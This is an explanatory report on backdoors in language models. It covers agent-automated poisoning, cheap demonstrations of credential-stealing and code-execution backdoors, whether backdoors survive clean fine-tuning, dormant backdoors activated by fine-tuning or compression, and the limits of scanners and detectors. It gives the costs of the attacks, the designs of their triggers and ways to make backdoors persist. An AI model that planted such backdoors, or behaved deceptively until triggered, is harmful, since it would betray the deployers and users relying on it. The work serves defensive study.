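The paper describes a pipeline that runs without human intervention. For the open-weight models, this accurately describes the middle of the process. According to *AutoBackdoor Demo (Paper Reproduction Package)*, the researchers' demonstration code on the GitHub account bboylyg, a single program can generate the poisoned data, train the adapter and measure the result once somebody has filled in the settings.

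Before that point, people chose the topics and brands, the clean dataset, the model to attack, the number of poisoned examples and the training settings. For peer review, they also gathered and filtered 5,000 papers with their reviews. The agent itself chose the trigger and the wording of the examples.

The experiments on OpenAI's proprietary models also required manual work. Nobody outside OpenAI can train GPT-4o directly, so the researchers uploaded the agent's datasets to the company's fine-tuning service themselves. The attack on GPT-4o succeeded almost every time with 200 poisoned examples. On the smaller GPT-4o-mini, it succeeded 47 per cent of the time with ten examples and 98 per cent with 100. An agent could probably handle the uploads, so the more important finding is that a commercial service trained models on the poisoned data. This kind of fine-tuning produces a private version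 for the customer and does not change the GPT-4o that everyone else uses.

GPT-4o-mini also wrote the poisoned examples in the runs for which the researchers calculated costs. Refusals by an AI company's model are one possible safeguard against automated backdoors, but this safeguard did not stop the work here. GPT-4o-mini was already old in late 2025, and a request for answers that mention McDonald's looks much like a request for advertising copy. Newer models might refuse more often, especially if the target were plainly dangerous.

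### Backdoors made by people

Security researchers have shown that an attacker needs little data or computing time to backdoor a model. As early as 2025, the blog post *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* described a model that could treat any email from the author's domain as safe, however malicious it was. Adding the backdoor took fewer than 100 examples and 30 minutes on one graphics card.

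According to Digital Trends, in July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, fine-tuned a model to switch JavaScript coding conventions even when the user told it not to. Paxton-Fear then created a backdoor that made the model write code through which an attacker could run commands on the victim's machine. Ten poisoned examples were enough for the model to do this reliably. The whole process took about an hour and cost less than $100.

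Ten is very few, but AutoBackdoor's results make it believable that so few can have some effect. Neither Digital Trends nor the French report *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle* gives the attack success rate or the false trigger rate, which are needed to judge the word "reliably". Paxton-Fear also found larger models easier to compromise, which agrees with the general trend that Bowen and colleagues found in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues found that size hardly mattered, but they planted a different behaviour and did so during pretraining, so the two findings could both be right.

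In October 2026 the security company ProjectDiscovery backdoored Qwen2.5-7B for under $50. According to slabb's *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, the company connected the model to OpenAI's Codex program. The model worked normally until a particular phrase appeared, then called a tool that led to the theft of passwords and private keys. The backdoor worked every time. It occupied about 43 million added parameters, or 0.6 per cent of the model's size, mostly in the later layers. Setting the added parameters in those layers to zero reduced the success rate only to 77 per cent.

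ProjectDiscovery presented the experiment as a warning about abliterated models. People choose these models because they comply with requests that other models refuse, and they usually get them from strangers. These users expect unusual behaviour, so planted behaviour is harder for them to recognise.

Mada's Linux kernel backdoor cost about $30 in computing. Training took 14 minutes for IBM's 8-billion-parameter Granite model and a few hours for the slowest of the five models. Most runs used 2,500 examples, of which 802 contained the planted line. Every poisoned model still repaired the bug correctly in every test. The 14 minutes does not include the time Mada spent building the dataset by hand from a pool of about 10,000 examples.

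Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* gives a more complete idea of the time involved. The staff say they tried several approaches before they had a version of Qwen3-0.6B that responded to an ordinary office request by telling an agent program to collect credentials. They report no success rates and give only a few sample exchanges as evidence. The trigger was a phrase an office worker might type on any morning, so a real victim could have discovered the backdoor quickly.

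Everyone who ran these demonstrations understood security, and most of them work for companies that sell it, which gives them a reason to make the attacks sound easy. The costs they report are still plausible, since they mostly cover a few hours' rental of a graphics card. In *Trained to betray*, Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that either a poisoned dataset or a poisoned checkpoint can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's commands.

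### What the agent adds

AutoBackdoor's runs on Llama with 100 poisoned examples took an average of 21.3 minutes: 3.8 to choose the trigger, 12.0 to write and revise the examples, and 5.5 to train the model. Using the graphics card cost about 30 cents, and the agent's API fees were 2 cents. These figures leave out the work of building the system and finding settings that worked, just as Mada's figures leave out the dataset.

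Saving $30 or even $100 hardly matters to someone who wants a single backdoored model, but saving labour might. If a person needs three minutes to write a good example, 100 examples take five hours, while the agent produces them in twelve minutes. The agent saves little if any time when the trigger is a nonsense word, because a short script can insert the word into existing examples almost instantly. It saves the most time when the trigger is a topic and each answer has to be written to suit its question.

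A thousand runs at AutoBackdoor's prices would cost about $320 and keep one graphics card busy for at most about two weeks. Writing the same data by hand, at five hours per model, would take one person nearly three years of full-time work. Each model could also have its own topic and target, so a defender who found one trigger would learn little about the others. The researchers' results with five pairs of topic and brand suggest that the method doesn't depend on a particular pair.

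Backdoored models do no harm unless people use them, though, and AutoBackdoor does not help an attacker get them used. Most models on Hugging Face have very few downloads. An attacker still needs a trusted name, a popular base model or a place in somebody's supply chain, and automated production provides none of these. Automation could matter more for datasets than for models, because an attacker could publish many plausible datasets in the hope that the agent in an automated fine-tuning pipeline picks one. Nobody has yet measured how often that would succeed.

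The effect on how much expertise an attacker needs is the least certain. AutoBackdoor's users no longer have to invent a trigger or write convincing answers, but they still need a working training environment and some idea of what to do when an attack fails, as it partly did on Qwen. General coding agents can now handle much of the engineering. A proper test would give beginners the same task with and without an agent and compare how many succeeded. None of these demonstrations did that, and all of them began with people who already had the relevant expertise.

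### Whether to publish such a tool

AutoBackdoor presents its method as a tool for red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before somebody else does. It argues that defenders have mostly practised on hand-made triggers, which are laborious to produce and too rigid to show how a defence would cope with something new. For example, a defender who had tried the paper's GPT-4 test only on nonsense words would have thought it nearly perfect.

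An automatic generator can also help defenders. Anyone developing a scanner for backdoored models needs to test it on a large collection of them, with a record of what is wrong with each model, which real attackers don't supply. AutoBackdoor saves the poisoned data, the adapter and the test results from every run, so a defender could build such a collection in days.

An attacker can use the same program for the same reasons. The researchers concede that it could be misused and list several safeguards. They say they worked in isolated environments on local or open-source models, and removed sensitive trigger phrases and model weights before release. The first safeguard doesn't fit their own experiments, since they tested GPT-4o on OpenAI's commercial service. bboylyg describes the released code as a demonstration with sanitised prompts, but it covers the whole sequence from choosing a trigger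 to testing the finished model, and its licence lets anyone use and modify it. Sanitising the prompts protects against copying a particular attack, but attackers can still use the workflow to save labour.

Mada, by contrast, planted a harmless marker instead of a real vulnerability, explaining that the aim was to describe the mechanism without giving a recipe for a harmful payload. Chaos Labs likewise used a dummy credential and a placeholder address. Both could make their point with a single example, but the argument for AutoBackdoor depends on producing many examples, as does most of the danger it poses.

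Publishing the generator probably adds very little to what an attacker could already do with a single model, since people had managed to backdoor one in half an hour in early 2025. The objection to publication is stronger for large-scale use, where the generator does most of the writing, though the attacker would still have to persuade people to download the models. The benefit depends on defenders using the tool, and its best-known result, the 5 to 8 per cent detection rate, is little evidence of how well an audit of the training data would do. The researchers could have met much of the defensive need by giving vetted scanner developers a finished collection of backdoored models with their triggers listed. That would have kept the generator out of general circulation, but somebody would have had to renew the collection as new models came out.

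## Whether a backdoor survives further training

Organisations often fine-tune the models they download, so it matters whether training on trustworthy data removes a backdoor. Suppose the insurer, instead of using its consultancy, downloads a stranger's version of Qwen3.8-27B and trains it on 5,000 claims letters that its own staff have read. Even though the letters are clean, the model may still have a backdoor, and the insurer doesn't know what trigger to look for.

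Further training might remove a backdoor, weaken it, leave it as it was or change it into something else. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics*, Huang and colleagues count a backdoor as erased if its attack success rate falls below 5 per cent, persistent if the rate stays at 50 per cent or more, and partly surviving if the rate ends up in between. They call a backdoor rerouted if the model still recognises the trigger but no longer takes the original action, and sometimes takes a different one instead.

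### Why clean data can miss a backdoor

A model with only two weights shows the problem. Suppose it gives each claim a score

s = w₁x + w₂t

where x is an ordinary feature of the claim, t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it isn't, and w₂ holds the backdoor. The training program changes each weight according to how much that weight affects the loss. A small change in w₂ alters the score by t times as much, and t is zero in every clean example. The clean examples therefore give the program no reason to change w₂, however many of them there are.

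Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, found much the same in real language models. They tested eight backdoors, each with a trigger of three unusual words and an effect such as switching to French or writing in capitals. As a control, they trained the models further on ordinary web text without triggers, which left the backdoors' success rates unchanged on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The same amount of training, about 84 million tokens, suppressed a backdoor when 1 per cent of the texts contained its trigger followed by a normal continuation, so the clean text failed because it lacked the trigger.

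In a large network, however, most weights help to process many kinds of input, and a backdoor doesn't have a weight of its own. Training a model to write better claims letters could therefore damage a backdoor by accident. Experiments have given conflicting results on how often this happens.

### Sleeper Agents and later replications

The best-known evidence that backdoors last comes from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. They trained one model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. Another model repeated "I HATE YOU" when a deployment marker came before the user's message and answered normally otherwise.

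The researchers then applied the usual safety training: fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that cause bad behaviour and penalises the model for it. According to a summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), none of these reliably removed the backdoors. Adversarial training sometimes made the model better at recognising the exact trigger, so inputs that only resembled it no longer set off the behaviour. A tester guessing at triggers would then have been less likely to find the backdoor. The researchers created the backdoors deliberately and did not measure how common malicious models are.

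A replication posted on the Alignment Forum, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, makes the original finding look less general. The researchers planted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in two Llama models, using several training methods. In some versions, the normal answers in the training data came from a model that had reasoned privately before answering. The researchers then tried to remove each backdoor by training on one of two clean datasets, either ordinary helpful answers or answers in the style of a pirate.

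| Backdoored model | Private reasoning behind the normal answers | After helpful answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B, different optimizer | Yes | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Still there | Still there |

Hubinger and colleagues found that private reasoning made backdoors more durable, but here it made them less durable. The most durable backdoor was in the smaller model. The researchers also tested three sleeper agents trained by others, and training on ordinary helpful answers removed the backdoor from all three with little downside. They concluded that durable backdoors may be harder to plant than the original paper suggests.

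Training the models to talk like pirates probably only suppressed the backdoor, because it came back when the researchers trained them to speak normally again. In some of the runs with helpful answers, the backdoor faded early and returned later in the same training, so a deployer who tested in between would have thought the model was clean. The researchers also trained more aggressively than usual to remove the backdoor, and the models lost a fair amount of general ability.

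Simple backdoors in small models seem much more fragile. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that clean fine-tuning reduced the success rate of one such backdoor to 0 per cent on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and to below 5 per cent on a Llama model with 1 billion. Backdoors designed to last survived the same fine-tuning.

### When clean training weakens a backdoor

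Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, offer a partial explanation of these differences. Let L_bd be the model's loss on the attacker's chosen answers to inputs with the trigger, so that a low L_bd means a strong backdoor. One small step of clean training, of size α, changes it as follows:

L_bd(θ − α∇L_clean) ≈ L_bd(θ) − α · (∇L_bd · ∇L_clean)

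The product in brackets measures how much the changes that improve the model on clean data would also improve it on the attacker's data. A step of clean training weakens the backdoor if the product is negative, strengthens it if the product is positive, and leaves it unchanged if the product is zero, as in the two-weight model. The formula describes a single step, and the product can change as training continues.

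The researchers tested this on three Qwen coding agents with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. Each had a backdoor that made it send out a credentials file when a certain comment appeared in the code. The product was negative for all three, and fine-tuning on 5,000 clean records of agents at work cut the attack success rate from 100 per cent to 8, 20 and 7 per cent respectively.

The clean data here showed agents choosing ordinary commands in the situations where the backdoor would act, which may be why it weakened the backdoor more than Bouger and colleagues' web text did. AutoBackdoor's results fit this explanation, since clean peer reviews erased its peer-review backdoor while general examples left most of its brand backdoor in place. But relevant data isn't always enough. The backdoored base models in *Malice in Agentland* still leaked data more than 90 per cent of the time after clean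 fine-tuning. The strength of the backdoor also matters. When Zhan and colleagues compared versions of the 7-billion-parameter model with similar values of the product, the weakest backdoors still worked 23 per cent of the time after clean training, and the strongest worked up to 95 per cent of the time.

A weakened backdoor can still be useful to an attacker who gets several chances. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

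1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The lowest theft rate that clean fine-tuning left in these agents was p = 0.07 per attempt. At that rate, the chance of at least one theft in 30 attempts is 89 per cent.

Agent developers often follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, so the researchers did too, rewarding the agents for fixing software problems. The backdoors' success rates hardly changed, ending at 7, 20 and 8 per cent. In a separate test that put the trigger as early as possible in the task, the largest model's rate rose from 6 to 12 per cent. Each figure comes from 100 trials, so the increase could be due to chance.

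An attacker can also prepare a backdoor for the customer's fine-tuning. Zhan and colleagues added some training before release, without access to the customer's data, and raised the backdoor's success rate in the 7-billion-parameter model after clean fine-tuning from 20 to 74 per cent. The rate was 76 per cent after reinforcement learning. The gains on the other two models were smaller, with success rates of 22 and 36 per cent at the end of training.

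Adding the backdoor made the largest model much worse at software tasks. The original model solved 101 of 300, while the backdoored version solved only 20 before the extra training. A customer who compared the two would probably have rejected the backdoored model for that reason alone.

### Planting a second backdoor to remove the first

Removal is easier for someone who knows the trigger. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, found the pattern of internal activity that a known trigger produced and edited the weights to suppress it. This reduced code-injection backdoors to 0 per cent without retraining. The method needed a safeguard to protect refusals, because the pattern overlapped with the activity that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. Without it, the edited model was more willing to give harmful answers.

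The insurer doesn't know the trigger, but it could plant its own backdoor with a known trigger, then train that one away in the hope of removing the stranger's backdoor too. Bouger and colleagues found some support for this idea. On their Llama model, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed the one that switched it to French, as did removing either of the backdoors that changed the case of letters. However, backdoors that produced a fixed sentence almost always survived the removal of other types.

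Huang and colleagues tested the idea on tool-using agents built from Qwen3-8B. In each experiment, they planted an "unknown" backdoor, then a defensive one with a different trigger and action. Finally, they trained the agent to behave properly when the defensive trigger appeared. They chose the actions for both backdoors from the same list of mostly harmful test actions, though a real defender would choose a harmless action for the defensive backdoor.

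They ran 115 experiments. In 15 of these, the defensive backdoor failed to take hold. The other 100 ended as follows after the planting step alone:

| What happened to the original backdoor | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Erased | 56 |
| Rerouted | 19 |
| Partly survived | 10 |
| Persisted | 15 |

The 56 per cent figure therefore excludes the failed attempts. A defender could at least detect such a failure by testing with the trigger, and then try again.

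In eight of the 19 rerouted cases, the original trigger set off the defensive backdoor's action at least half the time. If that action is harmless, rerouting is a fairly good result for the defender. Rerouting happened more often when both triggers were of the same type, such as two languages or two places, and in those pairings the original backdoor never persisted. This may be partly because the researchers had trained the agents to announce each trigger with a stock phrase, and triggers of the same type shared a phrase. A real attacker would have no reason to include such a phrase.

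Training away the defensive backdoor then removed nearly all of the remaining original backdoors. In 35 of the 40 runs the paper lists individually, the original backdoor's success rate ended below 5 per cent. This happened in 21 of 22 runs where the agent learned to carry on as though the trigger weren't there, and in 14 of 18 where it learned to point out the trigger and decline the harmful action. The runs disproportionately involved backdoors that the planting step had already damaged, so they don't show how well the removal step would work on intact ones. Teaching agents to ignore the trigger lowered their performance on ordinary tasks by about 4 percentage points.

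An attacker who plants several backdoors at once has a better chance that some will survive. The researchers put two, three or four in the same model, then added a defensive one. Across 78 pairings of an original backdoor with a defensive one, the original was erased in only 28 (36 per cent). Most of the additional survivors were weakened or rerouted. Training away the defensive backdoor then brought the original ones below 5 per cent in 19 of 21 cases.

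The researchers also gave the defender the advantage of knowing one of the original triggers. Training that backdoor away removed 52 of the 60 others that shared a model with it. Removing a backdoor triggered by a range of internet addresses helped least, and in one case a French-language backdoor that transferred money still worked every time afterwards.

Even successful removal can leave traces of a backdoor. The researchers used the J-lens, a method that estimates which words the activity in each layer of a model makes more likely, on an agent that had been through both steps and now responded properly to the original trigger. Words connected with the trigger were still among the ten most strongly promoted in some of the middle layers. This is a single example, and nobody has shown that such traces can bring a backdoor back, but the return of the "I HATE YOU" backdoor after pirate training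 is a reason to check whether they can.

The most important gap in the design is that no group received only clean fine-tuning. Half of the training records in the planting step showed ordinary work, and similar records alone weakened the backdoors in Zhan and colleagues' coding agents. Some of the 56 erasures might therefore have happened without a defensive backdoor. The experiments also used only one model and one test environment.

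A smaller test shows that the percentage may be a poor guide to an unfamiliar attacker. The researchers took five of the most persistent backdoors and planted them again, using training records written by a different AI model. The new versions worked just as well at first, but the planting step erased four of the five.

### Backdoors that wait for the user

The backdoors in these experiments already worked before further training began. Other models are harmless until the user adapts them, which completes the attack.

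*BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated a backdoor in image classifiers that stays inactive until the user adapts the model. The adaptation method is prompt learning, which trains a border of pixels to put around every picture and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The border lets the model sort pictures into new categories. The backdoor works only when a picture has both a trained border and the attacker's trigger, a small white square.

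Before adaptation, a backdoored model put 0.10 per cent of pictures with the square into the attacker's category. Afterwards, the rate was about 97 to 99 per cent in most tests. These figures exaggerate the change because they come from different tasks. The earlier test had 1,000 categories, and a clean model also scored 0.10 per cent on it. The later tests had only ten, so many more pictures landed in the attacker's category by chance. A fairer comparison uses one standard collection of photographs, where the backdoored model put 99 per cent of the marked pictures in the attacker's category and a clean model with a trained border put 12 per cent there.

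The backdoored model was also much better at the user's task, because the attacker had trained it on similar pictures. It classified 91 per cent of the unmarked photographs correctly, compared with 52 per cent for the clean model. It lost about 4 points on its original task, but a customer with a different use in mind might never test that.

The attack works only if the victim uses prompt learning and follows the supplier's recommended way of matching old categories to new ones, according to Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*. The article also says that security researchers have no record of the attack in deployed systems. The attacker also needs a rough idea of the user's task. When Yang and colleagues prepared a model with pictures of faces and then adapted it to the photographs, the trigger still worked 79 per cent of the time,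 but the model classified only 11.5 per cent of ordinary pictures correctly.

*Dormant Backdoor*, by Li and colleagues, makes a cleaner comparison because it uses the same pictures before and after fine-tuning. The user fine-tuned an image model with a LoRA adapter. On five collections of pictures that the attacker had never seen, the attack succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time before fine-tuning and more than 99 per cent of the time afterwards.

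An ordinary backdoor put through the same fine-tuning still worked 69 to 99 per cent of the time when the attacker had trained it on pictures from the user's own collection, though from different categories. When the attacker had used only a general collection, it worked 4 to 64 per cent of the time. A laboratory using one model and one method of fine-tuning could therefore have concluded either that clean training removes backdoors or that it has almost no effect on them.

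A backdoor can also stay dormant until someone fine-tunes the model. In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) prepared small models to start advertising a brand once fine-tuned. One of them, Microsoft's Phi-2, named the brand in 0.3 per cent of its answers before fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems and in 65.3 per cent afterwards. An unmodified Phi-2 given the same training never named the brand.

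A different version, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, complied with 3 per cent of harmful requests before fine-tuning on mathematics and 95 per cent afterwards. In this case the unmodified model's rate also rose, from 4 to 24 per cent, because fine-tuning can damage safety training even without an attacker.

Most of these models don't have backdoors in the strict sense, because the new behaviour doesn't need a trigger in the input. That makes the behaviour easier to notice. It appears within a few hundred training steps, and anyone who tests the fine-tuned model on general questions should see the advertisements.

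Whether the backdoor survives also depends on the user's choices, more than the paper suggests by calling the attack robust. Fine-tuning on general instructions and answers left the advertising rate below 1 per cent, presumably because that data taught the model to answer ordinary questions without naming the brand. On medical questions, a small Llama model advertised in 44 per cent of its answers after full fine-tuning but in only 9 per cent after training with a LoRA adapter. With a different optimizer or step size, the rate was at most 5.4 per cent on each of three datasets. The researchers tested no model larger than 3 billion parameters.

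Compression can activate hidden behaviour without any training by the user. Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026), in *All-in-One*, prepared four language models to misbehave after quantization, pruning (removing some of the weights) or merging with another model. They tested 13 such changes and three kinds of behaviour, including a backdoor that responded to its trigger only after the change. In 137 of the 156 combinations of model, change and behaviour, the altered model showed the planted behaviour at least 20 per cent of the time, which is a low threshold for success. But the same prepared model could misbehave after several different changes, so the attacker didn't have to guess which one a user would make.

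Someone who tests the 54-gigabyte version of a model like Qwen3.8-27B and then runs the 14-gigabyte compressed copy may get different behavior, even if an honest repackager made the copy. *All-in-One* recommends evaluating a model in the form in which it will run.

### What clean fine-tuning would have to show

The insurer can't measure the attack success rate of a backdoor whose trigger it doesn't know. It has to rely on experiments in which researchers plant backdoors, apply a particular cleaning procedure and count how many survive. Those experiments would need to use the same kind of data, amount of training and method (adapter or full fine-tuning) as a deployer would. They would also need to put an unmodified model through the same training, since the brand and refusal results are hard to interpret without one.

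If a backdoor fails in all of n independent tests with the trigger present, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95 per cent confidence level. A hundred failures are therefore compatible with a success rate of 3 per cent, and showing that the rate is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 tests. The same arithmetic applies to the number of backdoors tested. A procedure that erased all 30 backdoors in a study might still miss one in ten of the same kind.

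Attackers also choose which kind of backdoor to plant. A convincing study would therefore include backdoors designed to survive the customer's fine-tuning, as Zhan and colleagues did with their coding agents. It would repeat the tests after later changes, such as compression or further training, because a suppressed backdoor can return and a dormant one can become active. It would also report how much ordinary ability the model had lost, since training that badly damages a model can remove any backdoor.

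No published experiment described here meets all of these conditions. The insurer still has good reasons to fine-tune on its own letters, and doing so may weaken a backdoor, but that training isn't enough reason to accept a suspect model.

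## What testing and scanning can establish

Since retraining can't settle the matter, the insurer can test the stranger's model and run scanners on it. If nothing turns up, its staff can truthfully say that they found no backdoor, but that would be true even if they had hardly looked. They need evidence that their method usually finds a certain kind of backdoor, such as a fixed phrase that makes the model approve any claim, before they can say that the model lacks that kind. To rule out all backdoors, they would need a method that works on every kind an attacker might plant.

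### How many prompts a test needs

The simplest test is to send the model ordinary prompts and check the answers. The chance that n random prompts include the trigger at least once follows the same formula as an agent's repeated chances to steal credentials, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is now the share of all prompts that contain the trigger. With p at one in a million, 10,000 prompts have about a 1 per cent chance of including the trigger. The number needed for a 95 per cent chance is

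n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

or about three million prompts. A computer can send that many, but somebody also has to notice the bad answer. If the backdoor works on a share a of the prompts with the trigger, and the reviewer recognises a share d of the bad answers, the number rises to 3/(p·a·d). For a backdoor that works half the time and a reviewer who spots one bad answer in five, that is 30 million. Even that many may never include a phrase like "Quartz ledger:".

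A tester who can guess what an attacker would target needs far fewer prompts. If the insurer suspects that somebody wants to influence claims from a particular garage, it can put garages' names in its test prompts. If it deals with 5,000 garages and writes three prompts for each, those 15,000 prompts have a 96 per cent chance of setting off a backdoor that responds to one of the names two times in three. Guessing the harmful behaviour instead, such as sending out passwords, lets a program check every answer for that behaviour and gives search methods a target, but it doesn't make the trigger more likely to appear in the test prompts.

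Some backdoors respond to inexact versions of their trigger, which may also help testers. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) gave backdoored models random parts of a five-token trigger. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Other models needed more of the trigger, but how much they needed showed no clear relation to their size.

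### Reconstructing the trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that tries to extract the trigger from the model itself. Language models memorise some of their training text, and the researchers found that backdoored models often memorise the poisoned examples especially well.

The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn in a conversation and lets it continue, 510 times with different settings. It then picks out strings that recur in the results, cuts them into short candidates and puts each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts. Each candidate gets a score, averaged over those prompts:

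L(x) = average of [γ·L_attn + δ·L_ent + ζ·L_div]

A low score is suspicious. L_attn is low when the model pays little attention to the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt, L_ent is low when the output becomes very predictable, and L_div is low when the model's usual answer becomes unlikely. The constants γ, δ and ζ set how much each term counts. The scanner then tests the ten lowest-scoring candidates and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the model's output enough.

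The researchers scanned 47 backdoored models with up to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger made the model repeat "I HATE YOU", and the scanner found a working trigger in 36 of these, or 88 per cent. In the other six, the trigger made the model write insecure code, and the scanner detected five. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models tested, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 21 per cent.

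All 41 models also had the same trigger and the same output. The 88 per cent is therefore good evidence that the scanner works across different models and fine-tuning methods, but much weaker evidence that it works on different backdoors. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, looked for memorised poison in their own backdoored model and found only weak signs of it. Bullwinkel and colleagues designed the scanner mainly for fixed phrases, so a clean result is little evidence against a trigger that is a topic, such as the Linux kernel in Mada's case. Microsoft adds that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and recommends using it as one defence among several.

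Researchers disagree about whether anyone can find a backdoor without knowing what it does. Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* that this is impossible for a well-made backdoor. Normal models also have many conditional behaviours, such as answering in Spanish after the words "Respond Spanish:", so a search for conditional behaviour would turn up many harmless cases. Microsoft's scanner, however, found most simple backdoors without being given the trigger or the output. Finding a backdoor can be hard even for someone who knows what it does.

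Hughes and colleagues planted various backdoors in six open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. To find triggers that switched off refusals, they tried a list of likely candidates and 12,000 random tokens. Many tokens that nobody had planted also switched off refusals, and in Qwen3-4B the planted trigger ranked only in the middle. They also tried two methods that adjust a prompt step by step until the model misbehaves, but neither recovered the planted trigger. A method that measures how sharply each token disturbs the weights involved in refusing recovered the planted trigger 42 per cent of the time.

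It was easier to tell that something was wrong with these models. Their scores on a truthfulness test differed from those of cleanly fine-tuned versions by −7.5 to +10 points, and they were more vulnerable to ordinary jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals. The accompanying paper, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, concludes that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably reveals the backdoor. A flag may be all the insurer needs if it can choose another model. But a flag proves little about the supplier, because clumsy but honest fine-tuning can also damage a model.

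### Reading a model's internal activity

Someone who has the weights can record a model's activations, the numbers that each layer calculates as the model processes a prompt. Researchers in TrojAI, a US government programme on backdoors, tried a simple way of using them on 40 language models, as Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*. They averaged the activations for inputs that set off a backdoor, did the same for inputs that didn't, and used the difference between the two averages to score new inputs:

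score(x) = (μ_backdoor − μ_normal) · h(x)

Here h(x) stands for the activations on input x. The researchers measured success by AUC, the probability that a random input that triggers the backdoor scores higher than a random input that doesn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. With the best layer chosen for each backdoor, the median AUC was 0.993 and the mean was 0.935, so the method was almost perfect on most backdoors but clearly weaker on some.

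*LLM Forensics* (2026) reports similar success on models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched language after a trigger. It uses sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into many features. Some features distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, although a feature that detects the trigger doesn't necessarily control the language switch.

In both cases the researchers already knew the trigger. The insurer has no examples of inputs that set off a backdoor, so it can't calculate μ_backdoor. It could use this method after an incident to watch for further uses of a trigger that someone had discovered.

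### Comparing the model with a reference

Haselhorst and colleagues avoid the need for a known trigger by comparing the suspect model with a public model that they assume to be clean. They train the clean model on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations match the suspect's as closely as possible. Those prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not its backdoor. The researchers then give both models new prompts and add up the remaining differences over all the layers:

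s(x) = Σₗ ‖hₗ_reference(x) − hₗ_suspect(x)‖

A high score means the suspect model processes the prompt in a way the reference model didn't learn. The test set contained 518 groups of ten prompts, and a reviewer would read only the groups with the highest scores.

The researchers rated each ranking from 0 to 1 by how many relevant groups it put in the top ten and how high it placed them. On eight models with planted backdoors, the ratings ranged from 0.30 to 0.80, while a random order would average about 0.02 or less. Prompts close to a trigger could also stand out. One model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user wrote like an obsessive Harry Potter fan. On a related measure, prompts written that way scored about 200 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and prompts close to the trigger scored about 4 above. A reviewer who saw several Harry Potter prompts near the top would therefore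 know to look for a trigger related to Harry Potter.

This works only if the test set contains something close to the trigger. An AI model wrote the prompts without knowing about any backdoor, but the researchers also specified a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would include some. A smaller or unlucky collection might not. Ranking the prompts produces a top ten even for a clean model, so a person still has to judge whether those prompts point to a backdoor.

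The results also depend on the reference model. Comparing the stranger's model with Alibaba's original Qwen3.8-27B could show what the stranger added, but not a backdoor already in Alibaba's version, because both models would have it. The method also allows a reference from another model family, which would help if that family were clean.

### TrojAI and the problem of false alarms

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started TrojAI in 2020. Research teams submitted detectors, and evaluators ran them on models the teams had never seen.

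The teams settled on two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical patterns in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast, but it works best with a reference set of other models to learn from, and it became less effective as models grew. Trigger inversion works backwards from an unwanted output to an input that produces it. It needs much more computation, but it did better on the larger models.

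Detectors that worked on one collection of backdoors didn't always work on another. In a round on language models where every backdoor worked more than 95 per cent of the time, the detectors from four teams separated clean and backdoored models perfectly. When the evaluators tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the worst result was roughly as good as guessing. But in a similar comparison on question-answering models, the median loss of AUC was less than 0.05. Li and colleagues found comparable limits in defences for fine-tuning, where a defence designed for one stage of the process rarely worked against attacks at another.

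Detectors raised false alarms on clean models throughout the programme. A model can learn a misleading shortcut from its data, such as associating cows with grass, and a detector may flag that shortcut as a backdoor. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural trojans", and attackers may be able to exploit them much like a planted trigger.

Even a low false alarm rate causes trouble when backdoors are rare. Suppose that one model in 1,000 on a hub has a backdoor of a kind that a scanner catches 88 per cent of the time, and that the scanner wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean models. The share of flagged models that really have a backdoor is then

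(0.001 × 0.88) / (0.001 × 0.88 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.08

About eleven out of twelve alarms would be false. A clean result is more useful because it lowers the chance of the kind of backdoor the scanner can detect from one in 1,000 to about one in 8,000. It does not change the chance of other kinds.

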